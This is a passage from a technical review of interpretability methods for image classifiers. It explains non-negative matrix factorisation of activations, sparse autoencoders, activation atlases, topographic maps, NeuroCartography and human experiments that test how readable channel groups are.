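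NMF takes no account of which positions are next to each other, so shuffling the rows of $A$ would only shuffle the heat maps in the same way. If a group's heat map nevertheless covers one compact patch, the activations themselves are responsible. (Overlapping receptive fields account for some of that compactness.)

For the last step, the notebook uses the same estimate as AEVis, activation times gradient, but for a group instead of a channel. With $Y$ as the class score, this is

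$$\text{effect}_k=\sum_{p,c}H_{p,k}\,W_{k,c}\,\frac{\partial Y}{\partial A_{p,c}}.$$

If the gradient in the small example were (0.5, 0, −0.1) at every position, group 1 would contribute 3 to the class score and group 2 would contribute −1. For a picture of a dog and a cat, Lucid printed these estimates for a middle layer of GoogLeNet:

| Group, from left to right | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
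| Labrador retriever | 3.75 | 3.76 | −1.20 | 0.71 | −0.53 | −2.12 |
| Tiger cat | −0.51 | −0.31 | −1.98 | 0.68 | 1.18 | 0.77 |

The notebook sorts the groups by where their heat maps peak horizontally. The two leftmost groups favour "Labrador retriever" and the two rightmost favour "tiger cat", as expected with the dog on the left. Group 4 raises both scores by almost the same amount, so it hardly helps tell the animals apart.

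These estimates assume that the score changes linearly with the group's activation. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* treats this assumption as safe between adjacent layers, where the relation is nearly linear. Over longer distances, it cites practical experience that the estimates stay fairly consistent, but acknowledges that other researchers have found many attribution methods unreliable.

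An analyst can also factorise the gradients, or the products of activations and gradients. According to the article, activations are suited to studying what the network detected, gradients to studying what would change its behaviour, and the products to studying what caused the present answer. Gradients can be negative, so the last two need a method that allows negative numbers.

Another variant is meant to make groups in an early layer combine neatly into groups in a later one. Before factorising, it splits each activation into one entry per later group, in proportion to the absolute size of its estimated effect on that group. A neuron with an activation of 6 and effects of 2 and −1 on two later groups becomes two entries, 4 and 2. A channel that supports one later group at the dog's head and another at its feet can then end up in two separate early groups. Olah and his co-authors weren't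 confident that this was the best method.

### The number of groups and the starting point

The analyst has to choose the number of groups. Lucid uses six for the dog and cat and five for a picture of flowers, without giving a reason. Reconstruction error alone can't determine the number, because adding a group never increases the lowest achievable error. With 196 groups, every position could have its own group, so the error would be zero, but the result would be the same as cutting by position.

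The error can still show that there are too few groups. In the small example, two groups reproduce the table exactly. With only one, the best approximation leaves 22% of the table's sum of squares unexplained. It also assigns channel 3 an activation of about 0.9 at position 1, where the channel was inactive.

A harder problem is that different groups can fit equally well. Take two positions and two channels:

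$$A=\begin{pmatrix}3&2\\2&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

One exact factorisation makes each position a group, with the directions (3, 2) and (2, 3). Another, also exact, makes each channel a group, with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). If channel 1 detects ears and channel 2 detects grass, the first factorisation gives two pictures that both mix ears with grass, and the second gives one picture of an ear and one of grass.

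The four-position example doesn't have this ambiguity. Its two groups are the only exact answer, apart from their order and scale. Group 1 is zero in channel 3 and group 2 is zero in channel 1, so any other pair of directions would need a negative number somewhere. ReLU puts many zeros in real activation tables, but usually nothing guarantees that they fall where they would make the answer unique.

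NMF algorithms start with a guess for $H$ and $W$ and improve it step by step, so different starting guesses can lead to different answers. The result may also be one that no small change improves but that isn't the best available. The obvious precaution is to repeat the factorisation from several starting guesses, and with one group more and one fewer, and to place most trust in the groups that recur.

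A group that appears every time the factorisation is run may still be specific to one image, which is why *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* warns against reusing groups on other images. Both the group's heat map and its direction may fail to carry over. If a dog's ear and its collar always appear in the same cells of one picture, with activations such as (4, 2) and (2, 1), NMF can describe both channels perfectly with the single direction (2, 1). That direction cannot describe a second picture in which a collar lies on a shelf, with activations (0, 3).

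### Factorising many photographs together

The remedy is to let the photographs share their directions. Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*, stacked the tables of $n$ images on top of each other:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}A_1\\ \vdots\\ A_n\end{pmatrix}\approx HW.$$

$A$ now has a row for every position in every image. Each column of $H$ can be reshaped into $n$ heat maps, one per photograph, while $W$ still has only one direction per group. A group therefore highlights the parts of the photographs that the network represents similarly across the whole set. With five groups, the software processed more than 6,000 photographs at once, taking less than a millisecond per photograph.

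Collins and colleagues chose NMF over principal component analysis, even though principal component analysis gives a smaller squared error for the same number of patterns. Principal components contain negative numbers, so one component can cancel part of another, which makes each one hard to interpret. NMF avoids this because its groups have no negative values and can only add to each other.

In photographs of a gymnast, a single group covered most of her body. Two groups separated her midsection from her limbs, three separated her arms from her legs, and four included a group for the beam. The researchers ran a new factorisation for each number of groups, so nothing forced the smaller parts to nest inside the larger ones. The nesting is therefore reasonable evidence of a hierarchy in the activations, at least for these photographs.

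They also measured overlap with parts that people had outlined. For cows and horses they used three groups and named them after looking at only five of about 140 images. The table compares the average intersection over union, in percent, with that of a method trained on outlined parts:

| | Cow: head | Cow: neck and torso | Cow: leg | Horse: head | Horse: neck and torso | Horse: leg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
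| Three NMF groups | 40.5 | 59.5 | 21.6 | 28.9 | 54.8 | 28.9 |
| Trained on outlines | 41.6 | 61.0 | 31.0 | 47.2 | 66.7 | 38.2 |

This is a good result for a method that was given no outlines. It also provides evidence that a low reconstruction error can't, because the people who drew the outlines knew nothing about the network's activations.

In other tests the scoring was more generous. The software matched each group to every part it covered at least half of, then scored the group against those parts combined, so the target depended on what the group had already highlighted. One elephant group, for example, counted as "torso/back/head". But groups that find small parts score low. Each group's mask contains roughly the top quarter of all pixels in the set, so a part that fills 2% of the pixels can't score above 8%. One group reliably found aeroplane wheels but scored poorly, which Collins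 and colleagues attributed to the coarse heat maps.

The number of groups mattered here too. On a smaller collection, the average overlap was usually best with three to five groups. It varied with the starting point and was clearly lower for ResNet-101 than for the VGG networks. Scores can fall as groups are added without the groups getting worse. Two groups for motorbikes marked the top and bottom of the wheels, which had no separate labels. With four groups, one marked the people who appear in 60% of the motorbike photographs.

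To locate whole objects, the researchers used a single group, thresholded its heat map and drew a box around the largest connected component. On PASCAL VOC 2007 this found 42.9% of the objects, or 43.5% after they refined the outlines. The best earlier method in their comparison found 42.0%. Deep Descriptor Transforming, described earlier, reported 46.9% on the same collection, though the two teams may have filtered the photographs differently. With only one group, the group may cover the background instead of the object.

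*CRAFT* (2022) makes the directions reusable on new photographs. It cuts many images into crops, factorises the crops' activations, and stores the resulting $W$ as a bank of concepts. For a new image, it keeps $W$ fixed and finds the best-fitting non-negative weights. With the two directions from the small example, a new row (2, 3, 4) gets the weights 1 and 2 and an error of zero. For a row (0, 5, 0), the best weights leave two thirds of the sum of squares unexplained. An analyst should check this error before trusting a heat map on a new picture, because almost any picture will get some weights. To split a concept it has already found into smaller ones, the method can also repeat the factorisation in an earlier layer, using images that contain that concept.

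### Sparse autoencoders on vision networks

NMF with five or six groups gives an overview of a picture. Sparse autoencoders, with their dictionaries of thousands of directions, aim for something closer to a full inventory. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, show that the two methods solve versions of one problem. Both approximate the table of activations by a table of weights times a dictionary of directions, and they differ in what they allow:

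| Method | Restriction |
|---|---|
| K-means clustering | each row uses exactly one direction |
| Principal component analysis | the directions are at right angles to each other |
| NMF | no negative numbers in either table |
| Sparse autoencoder | a small network computes the weights, and only a few per row differ from zero |

A sparse autoencoder's feature thus has the same two parts as an NMF group. Its weights across the positions of a photograph form a heat map, and its dictionary entry is a direction that an analyst can render. The autoencoder scales better than NMF because it trains in small batches, so the table can have hundreds of millions of rows. It also accepts negative activations, which often occur in vision transformers and which plain NMF can't handle.

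Fel and colleagues compared the methods on four vision models, using two variants of NMF that accept negative numbers. For the same number of active directions, sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations better but were less stable. The researchers trained the same autoencoder four times on the same data, changing only the random seed, then paired the directions from different runs to make the matches as close as possible. For one common type of autoencoder on the image model DINOv2, the average cosine similarity between paired directions was about 0.5. They interpreted this, as a first approximation, to mean that half of the concepts survived a rerun and half were new. An average of 0.5 could also mean that most directions had changed somewhat.

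The proposed solution, the "archetypal" autoencoder, restricts every direction to a weighted average of real activations or, in a relaxed version, to something close to one. These autoencoders were about as stable as the older methods, and the relaxed version reconstructed activations as well as ordinary autoencoders did.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, dispute the claim about stability. The archetypal runs all started from the same dictionary, produced by k-means clustering, whereas the ordinary runs started from different random ones. Agreement between the archetypal runs therefore doesn't show that the data lead to one answer. When Brzozowski and Chung gave both types random starting points on a small language model, the ordinary autoencoders' dictionaries became similar across runs faster. After 50 million tokens, the average distance from a direction to its nearest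 counterpart in the other run was about 0.17 for the ordinary type and 0.35 for the archetypal one.

They also found that the measure is flawed because cosine similarity makes unrelated directions look alike when all activations share a large common component. The k-means centres for DINOv2 had an average similarity of 0.30 to one another, which fell to zero once the researchers subtracted the mean. The objection seems right about the stability comparison, but keeping directions close to real activations may still have other benefits, a question the researchers leave open.

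A picture of one feature from one training run should come with a check that a run with a different starting point finds the feature again. Interpretability can't replace this check, since *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that, in language models, features that don't recur can still receive plausible explanations.

### A good reconstruction is not evidence of use

A low error shows that a few patterns are enough to describe the activations, but not that later layers use those patterns. For example, the two-by-two table above can be described exactly either by position or by channel, and a network that computes its answer from the table would give the same answer whichever description the analyst chose.

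*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* flattened the last 7-by-7 layer of an aircraft classifier into 49 rows of 768 channels per photograph and trained an autoencoder with 8,192 features on them. The features explained 99.8% of the variance in activations from photographs not used in training. Several had recognisable themes, such as landing gear or cabin windows. Yet setting any one of eight selected features to zero at every position didn't change the classifier's answer for any of the images tested.

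The features did mark places that affected the classifier's answer, even though no single feature was decisive. Blurring the photograph around the cells where a feature was most active changed the answer in 22% of cases, compared with 4.5% for random regions of the same size. Several features may carry the same evidence, in which case an analyst would have to suppress them together. The experiment covered eight features, hand-picked for being easy to interpret, and doesn't show whether a larger group would behave differently.

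The estimates Lucid prints connect a group to the network's answer, which reconstruction alone can't do. But they describe the effect of small changes, and a group's direction may be one of many that would receive a large estimate.

### Activation atlases

Some tools, such as the activation atlas, summarise an entire dataset in one display. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) ran one million ImageNet photographs through GoogLeNet and, for each photograph, recorded a list of all channels' activations at one random position. They used the UMAP algorithm to place the lists on a plane, with similar lists close together. They then laid a grid over the plane, averaged the lists in each cell and optimised an image for each average. They labelled each cell with the class it supported most, estimating this support as activation times gradient.

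The result looks like a map with regions for fur, animal legs, water, text, people and fruit. An atlas can show combinations of channels that no one thought to select. In a version limited to the classes "grey whale" and "great white shark", one picture on the shark side resembled the red stitching of a baseball, apparently because the network used the same detector for the stitching as for a shark's teeth and mouth. Pasting a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale changed the network's answer to "great white shark".

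Carter and colleagues then tested sets of ten patches for several pairs of classes, each on 1,000 photographs. The patches produced the intended wrong answer about two times in five, and random noise patches controlled for the effect of covering up the animal. This is better evidence than a convincing picture because it tested a prediction, based on the pictures, that could have failed. It supports the interpretation of particular cells but not of the whole atlas, and they stress that many cells yield no effective patch.

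The main weakness is the averaging. If a cell contains the activations (10, 0) and (0, 10), its average is (5, 5), and the atlas shows a combination of two features that never occurred together. UMAP is meant to keep such activations apart, but it can't always do so when reducing hundreds of dimensions to two. UMAP's settings and the size of the grid also affect the pictures. Clustering the activations directly would keep each average near real data. Carter and colleagues tried this but found the resulting images harder to interpret.

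Other methods keep explicit clusters instead of using a flat layout. *TopoAct* (2019) draws a graph of overlapping clusters from 300,000 lists of activations and optimises an image for each cluster's average. The graph can show branches and loops that a flat layout tends to hide. Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022), in *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, argue that a flat layout discards information and leaves the viewer to decide where one group ends. They divide each channel's activations by the channel's largest absolute value, then cluster whole images by the activations of all channels in a layer. They show the images in each cluster instead of an optimised picture.

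### Topographic activation maps

Each point in an atlas is a combination of channels, but in *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks with Topographic Activation Maps*, Krug, Ratul and colleagues (2022) gave each unit its own position and placed units with similar activity near each other. They based the layout on the coloured scalp maps that neuroscientists use to display brain activity.

The procedure takes sets of images, such as one set per class, and computes every unit's average activation on each set, minus the unit's average over all the sets. If three units have the profiles (3, −1, −2), (2, −1, −1) and (−2, 1, 1) over three classes, the layout should place the first two close together and the third far from them. UMAP computes a first layout, and a second algorithm spreads the units out evenly so that gaps don't exaggerate the size of a region. The software then draws one map per class,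 with red for units above their average and blue for units below. Every map uses the same layout, so a viewer can compare classes quickly.

In a convolutional network, each point is a channel, and its colour shows the channel's average activation over all positions. A red region is therefore a group of channels that are active for the same class, and its location is unrelated to where anything is in a photograph.

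Krug and colleagues compared 11 ways of computing the layout, partly by counting connected components. They thresholded the red and blue areas, ignored specks smaller than 10 pixels and preferred layouts with a few large components. The combination of UMAP and even spacing performed best. This comparison measures how readable the map is. The layout algorithm is designed to place similar units together, so the regions are at least partly a product of the layout, and one would want to compute the layout from half of the images and colour it with the other half.

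The maps are more informative when used to compare sets of images. In one example, the researchers deliberately relabelled 90% of the T-shirts in a test set as trousers. The map for the misclassified "trousers" looked much like the one for correctly classified T-shirts, which exposed the mislabelling. They also divided face photographs by racial category and found that one VGG-16 layer's maps for these groups were easier to tell apart than maps for random sets of faces. They say this hints at which biases to test for in systems built on the network, but doesn't prove that such systems will be biased.

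*Neuroscience-Inspired Analysis and Visualization of Deep Neural Networks* (Krug, 2024) explains the reasoning behind such comparisons. People may not know what any unit detects, but they expect a cat and a lion to be more alike than either is to an elephant, and they can check whether the maps match that expectation. The comparison also works for speech and other data that don't make readable pictures.

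A topographic map shows which channels make up a region but not what the region responds to, whereas an atlas cell has a picture but doesn't show which channels produced it. The natural next step is to select a region of the map and optimise an input for it, which Krug and colleagues planned as future work. *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition with Learned Topographic Filter Maps* (2019) describes an earlier attempt with a speech recogniser that had to keep similar filters next to each other during training. But the inputs optimised for regions of its map showed no interpretable patterns, apparently because each feature was still spread over too many regions.

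## What people can read from the groups: experiments with human participants

Most of the judgements about readability described so far come from the people who made the pictures. For example, the researchers who optimised inputs for regions of the speech recogniser's map looked at the results themselves and found no pattern. A stricter test gives outsiders a task with a right answer, such as finding the one item that doesn't belong to a group.

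### Grouping channels by where they are active

Park, Das and colleagues (2021), in *NeuroCartography*, ran such a test on groups of channels in GoogLeNet. Their tool, also called NeuroCartography, groups channels of the same layer that are active in the same places on the same photographs. For one photograph, it marks every cell where a channel's activation is above zero and compares two channels by

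$$\mathrm{sim}(i,j)=\frac{\text{cells marked for both}}{\text{cells marked for at least one}}.$$

If one channel is active in 6 cells, the other in 5, and both in 4, their similarity is 4/(6 + 5 − 4) = 0.57. Network Dissection uses the same measure, intersection over union, to compare a channel with a labelled object instead of a second channel. Park and colleagues describe the marked cells as highly activated, but with a threshold of zero, a cell with an activation of 0.1 counts as much as one with an activation of 10.

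A layer with 512 channels has 130,816 pairs, and comparing all of them on 1.2 million photographs would take too long. The tool therefore starts with a rough sort. For each channel it records the 200 photographs with the highest peak activation, and it treats two channels as similar if their lists overlap. It doesn't compare the lists directly. It gives every photograph a random number and keeps only the smallest number on each list. If $s$ is the number of photographs on both lists divided by the number on at least one, two channels end up with the same smallest number with probability $s$. The tool repeats this with many random numberings and divides the results into $b$ bands of $r$ numbers each. Two channels land in the same bucket if all $r$ numbers agree in at least one band, which happens with probability

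$$1-(1-s^r)^b.$$

The rough sort uses $r=3$ and $b=2000$. Two channels that share 36 of their 200 photographs then have about an 86% chance of being matched, compared with about 3% for two that share 10. Within each rough group, the tool applies the same method to the activation maps on up to 100 photographs, with $r=15$ and $b=20$. On any one photograph, maps with a similarity of 0.9 match 99% of the time, compared with 9% for a similarity of 0.7. The amount of computation grows with the number of channels instead of the number of pairs.

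The rough sort may put a car channel and a road channel together because cars and roads appear in the same photographs. The second step separates them because they are active in different cells, which channel totals would not show. It also kept apart detectors for curves of different orientations. But a match on a single photograph is enough to join two channels, so some pairs may be grouped because of an accidental overlap. The method also cannot split a channel between groups, even the one for cat faces and car fronts, as Park and colleagues acknowledge.

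### What the tool displays

One view places the channels of all layers on a plane, with related ones close together. To compute it, the tool lists the channels that have a given photograph in their top 200, shuffles the list and takes neighbouring entries as related pairs. It then learns a vector $V_i$ for every channel by minimising

$$\sum_{(i,j)}\Big[\ell(V_i\cdot V_j)+\sum_{m}\big(\ell(-V_i\cdot V_m)+\ell(-V_j\cdot V_m)\big)\Big],$$

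where $\ell(x)=\log(1+e^{-x})$ gets smaller as $x$ grows, and $m$ runs over ten randomly chosen channels. The first term pulls related channels together and the others push random ones apart. UMAP then flattens the vectors to two dimensions. Dog faces and dog tails end up near each other on this plane, although they belong to different groups. A few channels sat far away from everything else, and their example patches showed that they detect watermarks, which can appear on a picture of anything.

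Another view shows a graph for one class. Each circle is a group of channels, and thicker lines mark stronger connections between layers. Pointing at a circle shows example patches for each of its channels. The tool includes a group if its channels are often among the five most active in their layer on photographs of that class. This measures how active the channels are, not how much they contribute to the network's answer, so a channel for balls could appear in the graph for sheepdogs if enough of the photographs showed dogs playing with balls.

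The user can also click a group to start a "concept cascade". Without using a photograph, the tool sets the whole activation map of every member to 1 and passes the result through the later layers. A dog-face group in a middle layer activated channels for furry dog faces in later layers. The cascade gives an idea of what the weights between layers would pass on, but no photograph activates a group everywhere while the rest of its layer stays inactive.

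### Finding the channel that does not belong

Park and colleagues recruited 244 participants on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each question showed example patches for six channels. Usually, five of the channels came from one group and the sixth, the intruder, was a random channel from elsewhere in the network. In the remaining questions, all six channels were random. Participants knew that a question might contain three to five related channels or none. They marked the channels they thought belonged together and gave them a short label.

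Of the 99 questions, 43% used groups from the tool, 43% used groups picked by hand, and 14% used random groups. The participants gave 3,374 answers.

| Source of the group | Wrongly included channels | Area under the curve | Similarity of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random channels | 30.6% | – | – |
| NeuroCartography | 11.8% | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Picked by hand | 6.1% | 0.97 | 0.59 |

The area under the curve is the chance that more people include a given real member than a given intruder, so guessing would give 0.5. For the last column, Park and colleagues used a language model to compare the labels different people gave the same group. For comparison, labels for different groups had an average similarity of 0.30.

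The groups from the tool did nearly as well as those picked by hand. On the random questions, the rate was 30.6%. If people who saw a group marked three to five channels, as the instructions implied, then they saw a group in between 37% and 61% of the random sets. People who judge groups by eye, without random sets for comparison, are therefore likely to see many groups that aren't there.

A random intruder makes the task fairly easy, because it may come from an early layer and show stripes next to five dog faces. An intruder that detects cat faces would better test whether participants can tell which channels belong to the group. The participants also saw separate patches for each member, not a joint picture of the group. The experiment is therefore evidence that people can recognise groups of channels that resemble each other, but it does not test whether they can interpret a combination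 of channels that look different on their own.

### Predicting activations from pictures

If a picture shows what a unit responds to, a viewer should be able to predict which other images will activate it. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, with a task that most later studies have copied. Participants see images that activate a unit strongly and images that activate it weakly, then choose which of two new photographs also activates it strongly. Chance accuracy is 50%. The units were single channels of GoogLeNet, and natural photographs helped participants more than optimised images did.

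In a follow-up described in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024), Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) tested how well people understand what causes a unit to activate. Participants predicted how an intervention, such as covering part of an image, would change the unit's activation. Optimised images improved their predictions but had little advantage over natural photographs, even though optimised images are supposed to contain only what the unit responds to.

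Both experiments tested only single units, so their results may not hold for groups. An optimised picture might help more for groups than it did for single units, because photographs that activate a whole group may contain so many other things. It might also help less, because the optimiser can draw the members' patterns side by side when no photograph combines them.

The optimised images in those experiments also predate VITAL, whose images people rated as easier to interpret than those of earlier methods. These ratings compare methods of making images and don't test how a group was chosen. They also measure how clear an image seems, and a clear image can still mislead. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) reports a related experiment on AlexNet, in which people judged whether optimised images of single units looked like familiar objects. Units in the output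 layer scored highest, at 71.2%. Comparing these judgements with the units' activations on photographs showed that units with recognisable images were not necessarily highly selective.

### Single channels against combinations

In "Choosing the right basis for interpretability" (revised March 2026), Colin and colleagues mainly wanted to compare single channels with combinations of channels. They took 80 channels from 43 layers of ResNet50 and found a partner for each. For each channel, they collected the 300 photographs that activated it most strongly and used CRAFT, the factorisation method described earlier, to split the layer's activations on those photographs into ten directions. The partner was the direction that was strongest on the most photographs. If a channel responded to cats and cars, and most of its top 300 photographs showed cats, its partner would probably be a direction for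 cats.

The experiments used the task that Borowski and colleagues had introduced, with nine strongly activating and nine weakly activating photographs. Each participant answered 40 questions, either all about channels or all about directions. The team recruited 481 people for three experiments and analysed the answers of the 392 who completed them successfully.

| Experiment | Participants | Correct with channels | Correct with combinations |
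|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, original task | 133 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, matched categories | 130 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, matched categories | 129 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

All three differences were statistically significant. In the second experiment, Colin and colleagues tried to correct a flaw in the first. If a unit responds to fish scales, the strongly activating photographs all show fish and the weakly activating ones might show dogs. A participant can then pick the new photograph with a fish in it without noticing the scales. They therefore chose weakly activating photographs from the same ImageNet categories where they could, and from related categories otherwise. This widened the gap from 4.7 to 8.9 percentage points. After inspecting the questions, they concluded that the correction had only partly worked.

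The advantage of combinations grew with depth. In both networks, people did better on directions from later layers (correlations of 0.35 for ResNet50 and 0.38 for VGG16). The correlations for single channels were weaker and not significant.

Colin and colleagues also measured how widely each direction spreads over the channels. If $d$ is a direction with non-negative weights for $p$ channels, the score is

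$$\frac{\sqrt p-\lVert d\rVert_1/\lVert d\rVert_2}{\sqrt p-1},$$

where $\lVert d\rVert_1$ is the sum of the weights and $\lVert d\rVert_2$ is the length of $d$, as in cosine similarity. With four channels, (1, 0, 0, 0) scores 1, (3, 4, 0, 0) scores 2 − 7/5 = 0.6 and (1, 1, 1, 1) scores 0. The average was 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16. The network whose directions are spread more widely is thus also the one where combinations helped more, which is what superposition would predict, although two networks are too few to establish a trend. It also mattered for comparing the networks. Judged by their channels, the two were equally easy to interpret, but judged by the directions, ResNet50 was easier.

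The experiments compared each channel with only the most prominent of ten directions. They therefore show that for a typical channel there is a related combination that people read more easily, but not that combinations in general are easier to read. The rotation experiment in Network Dissection suggests that random combinations would do worse. The researchers also acknowledge as a limitation that they factorised activations on photographs chosen for one channel rather than the activations of the full layer.

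*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reaches a similar conclusion about AlexNet, using principal components as the combinations. Principal components did better than single units on two measures of completeness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the network does. They were also more interpretable in a user study. Collins and colleagues had avoided principal components because they thought negative weights made them hard to interpret, so the user study's result is a little surprising. But the AlexNet result concerns the most important components, which may well be the clearest.

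### Pointing at a feature and describing it

A further weakness of the task with two photographs is that people can do better than chance even without the strongly activating images. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) replaced those images with photographs from the middle of each unit's ranking, which reveal hardly anything about the unit. People should then have been right 50% of the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet50 (62 participants) and 53.6% for a vision transformer (46 participants), presumably because the weakly activating images let them rule out one of the two answers.

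An earlier study ranked ResNet50 above the transformer, at 83% against 80%. When each network is measured from its own baseline, the transformer does better, at 27 points above baseline against 23 for ResNet50. The comparison of channels with combinations had no such baselines, so part of the advantage could come from easier elimination. However, the advantage grew when the categories were matched, which should have made elimination harder.

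The 2026 study replaces the choice with two open tasks. Participants see a picture made with MACO, nine photographs that strongly activate the feature, and heat maps showing where the feature is active in those photographs. In one task, they click on the place in a new photograph where the feature should be active. In the other, they describe the feature in a few words and say how confident they are. The features are directions from sparse autoencoders trained on six vision transformers. All of them are combinations of channels, and the study includes no single channels for comparison.

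A click counts for more the higher the activation at that place ranks among all places in the photograph. Let $p$ be the fraction of places with an activation no higher than at the click, and $p_\mu$ the same fraction for the photograph's average activation. The score is

$$s=\begin{cases}0.5\,p/p_\mu & \text{if } p<p_\mu,\\[2pt] 0.5+0.5\,(p-p_\mu)/(1-p_\mu) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A click on a place of average activation always scores 0.5, whether the feature is active in one small spot or over half the picture. If the average activation is higher than the activation at 80% of the places, a click where the activation is higher than at 90% of the places scores 0.75, and a click where it is higher than at 40% scores 0.25.

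After checks on attention and completion time, 377 participants and about 13,400 answers remained. The median click score ranged from 71% for DINOv2 to 86% for a transformer trained on labelled images. The team scored the descriptions by using CLIP to compare them with crops around the feature's strongest activations. Median description scores ranged from 0.253 to 0.274, above the 0.19 expected for descriptions of unrelated features. So people can often tell where a learned combination will be active and roughly what it represents.

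Participants' confidence was a poor guide to how well they understood the features. They were most confident about DINOv2's features, which ranked last on the clicking task and on agreement between descriptions. Relying only on participants' ratings therefore risks mistaking confidence for understanding.

Features active in a small area were easier to interpret, judging by a correlation across the six networks. If the same is true of groups selected on a single activation map, a compact connected component should be easier to read than the same number of scattered cells. The experiments did not test this directly.

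### Replacing the participants with a similarity measure

Experiments with people are slow and expensive. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) put the cost of one large study at $12,000 and proposed an interpretability index as a substitute. The index is the average similarity between pairs of the five images that activate a channel or direction most strongly. They mainly measured similarity with LPIPS, which compares two images by their activations in another trained network.

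Klindt and colleagues checked the measure by applying it to the same questions that the human participants answered. For each question, they used it to select whichever of the two new images was most similar to any one of the nine strongly activating images. The measure predicted the human choices moderately well for early layers of ResNet50, with an area under the curve of up to 0.71, and less well for later layers. They therefore restricted the rest of their analysis to an early layer with 256 channels.

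They then looked for directions in that layer by clustering its activations with k-means. These directions scored higher on the index than single channels and directions from NMF, principal component analysis and a sparse autoencoder. The k-means directions also did better than single channels in the simulated two-choice task, most clearly when the measure compared only the images' colours. The researchers then split the channels into high-scoring and low-scoring halves and clustered each half separately. The directions from the two halves scored about equally. Channels that are hard to read one at a time may therefore still form readable combinations, which is what people hope for when they select groups.

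But this result depends on the index, and people never judged the k-means directions. The comparison is also somewhat circular, because k-means clusters images with similar activations, and LPIPS rates images as similar if they have similar activations in another network. This gives k-means some advantage, and validation on single channels can't show how large it is.

*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024) develops this idea into a Machine Interpretability Score, the average probability that an image-similarity model picks the right answer in the two-choice task. The score correlates strongly with human results, but those results again come from single units. If the score reproduces the task closely enough, it presumably also allows the shortcut of ruling out the wrong answer.

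### Readable groups and groups that matter

A group is legible if people working independently pick out the same channels and describe them in similar words. Their agreement doesn't show that the network uses the group to choose between classes. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a score of 8 for "Maltese dog" and 7 for "tiger cat". One group of channels detects a watermark in the corner and adds 2 to both scores, so it doesn't affect which class scores higher. Another group, whose example patches show fur, car doors and leaves, adds 2 to the dog score and subtracts 1 from the cat score. Without that group's contribution, "tiger cat" would score higher.

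| | Maltese dog | Tiger cat | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All channels active | 8 | 7 | dog |
| Without the watermark group | 6 | 5 | dog |
| Without the mixed group | 6 | 8 | cat |

Almost everyone would recognise the watermark group, although it doesn't affect the network's answer. The answer depends on the mixed group, which most participants in an experiment like NeuroCartography's would reject. An analyst who kept only the groups that people can name would therefore leave the mixed group out of the explanation of this photograph.

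Colin and colleagues did check this when they compared channels with combinations. They estimated how much each channel and its partner direction contributed to the network's output on the 300 photographs. In ResNet50 they found no significant difference, and in VGG16 the directions contributed slightly more. The combinations people preferred were therefore no less important to the network than the channels. However, this estimate again used activation times gradient, and it may not hold for a change as large as removing a whole group.

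## What happens when a group is switched off or amplified: intervention experiments

To find out whether a network relies on a group, an analyst can change the group's activations, run the later layers again and compare the answers. If $M$ is a binary mask, switching the group off replaces the activation tensor $A$ with

$$A'_{x,y,c}=(1-M_{x,y,c})\,A_{x,y,c}.$$

Switching off a group is called ablation. To amplify the group, the analyst adds $\alpha M_{x,y,c}$ to each activation, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. An intervention measures the effect of such a change, which activation times gradient only predicts. Switching off almost any group changes something, so the result means little without a comparison, usually with groups drawn at random.

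### How NeurFlow selects its groups

Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *NeurFlow*, select channels by their influence on the layer above and then group them by what they respond to. (They use "neuron" for a whole channel.) To explain a class such as "bee", they take photographs that the classifier labels as bees and cut them into overlapping patches at full, half and quarter size, about 2,500 in total. The procedure then works down from the class's output unit:

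1. Find the 50 patches that activate the target unit most strongly.
2. Score every channel in the layer below by its influence on the target over those 50 patches.
3. Keep the 16 channels with the largest scores, whether positive or negative. These are the target's core channels.
4. Make each core channel a new target and repeat the first three steps one layer further down.
5. Sort each core channel's own 50 patches into clusters.
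6. Put channels in the same group if they have similar clusters.

The score in step 2 uses integrated gradients. For a channel $s$ it is

$$T_s=\sum_{\text{patches}}\;\sum_{x,y}A_{x,y,s}\cdot\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}g_n,$$

where $g_n$ is the gradient of the target's activation with respect to $A_{x,y,s}$ after scaling that activation down to $n/N$ of its real value. Cao and colleagues use $N=50$. Suppose the target computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(s-3)$ and $s$ is 5, so the target's activation is 2. Activation times gradient gives 5 × 1 = 5, which is more than the target has to lose. On the way from 0 to 5, however, the gradient is 1 for only the last 20 of the 50 steps, so the integrated gradient is 5 × 0.4 = 2. That is exactly what the target loses when the channel goes to zero.

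In step 5, the software describes each patch by the average activation of every channel in the layer, then repeatedly merges the most similar patches or clusters. It chooses how many clusters to keep by comparing how close each patch is to its own cluster and to the nearest other one. Step 6 repeats this process with the averages of the clusters. Suppose channel 1 has one cluster of petals and one of striped bodies, channel 2 has petals and pink cloth, and channel 3 has only striped bodies. Channels 1 and 2 then form a petal group, and channels 1 and 3 form a stripe group. NeuroCartography would have to assign channel 1 to only one of these groups.

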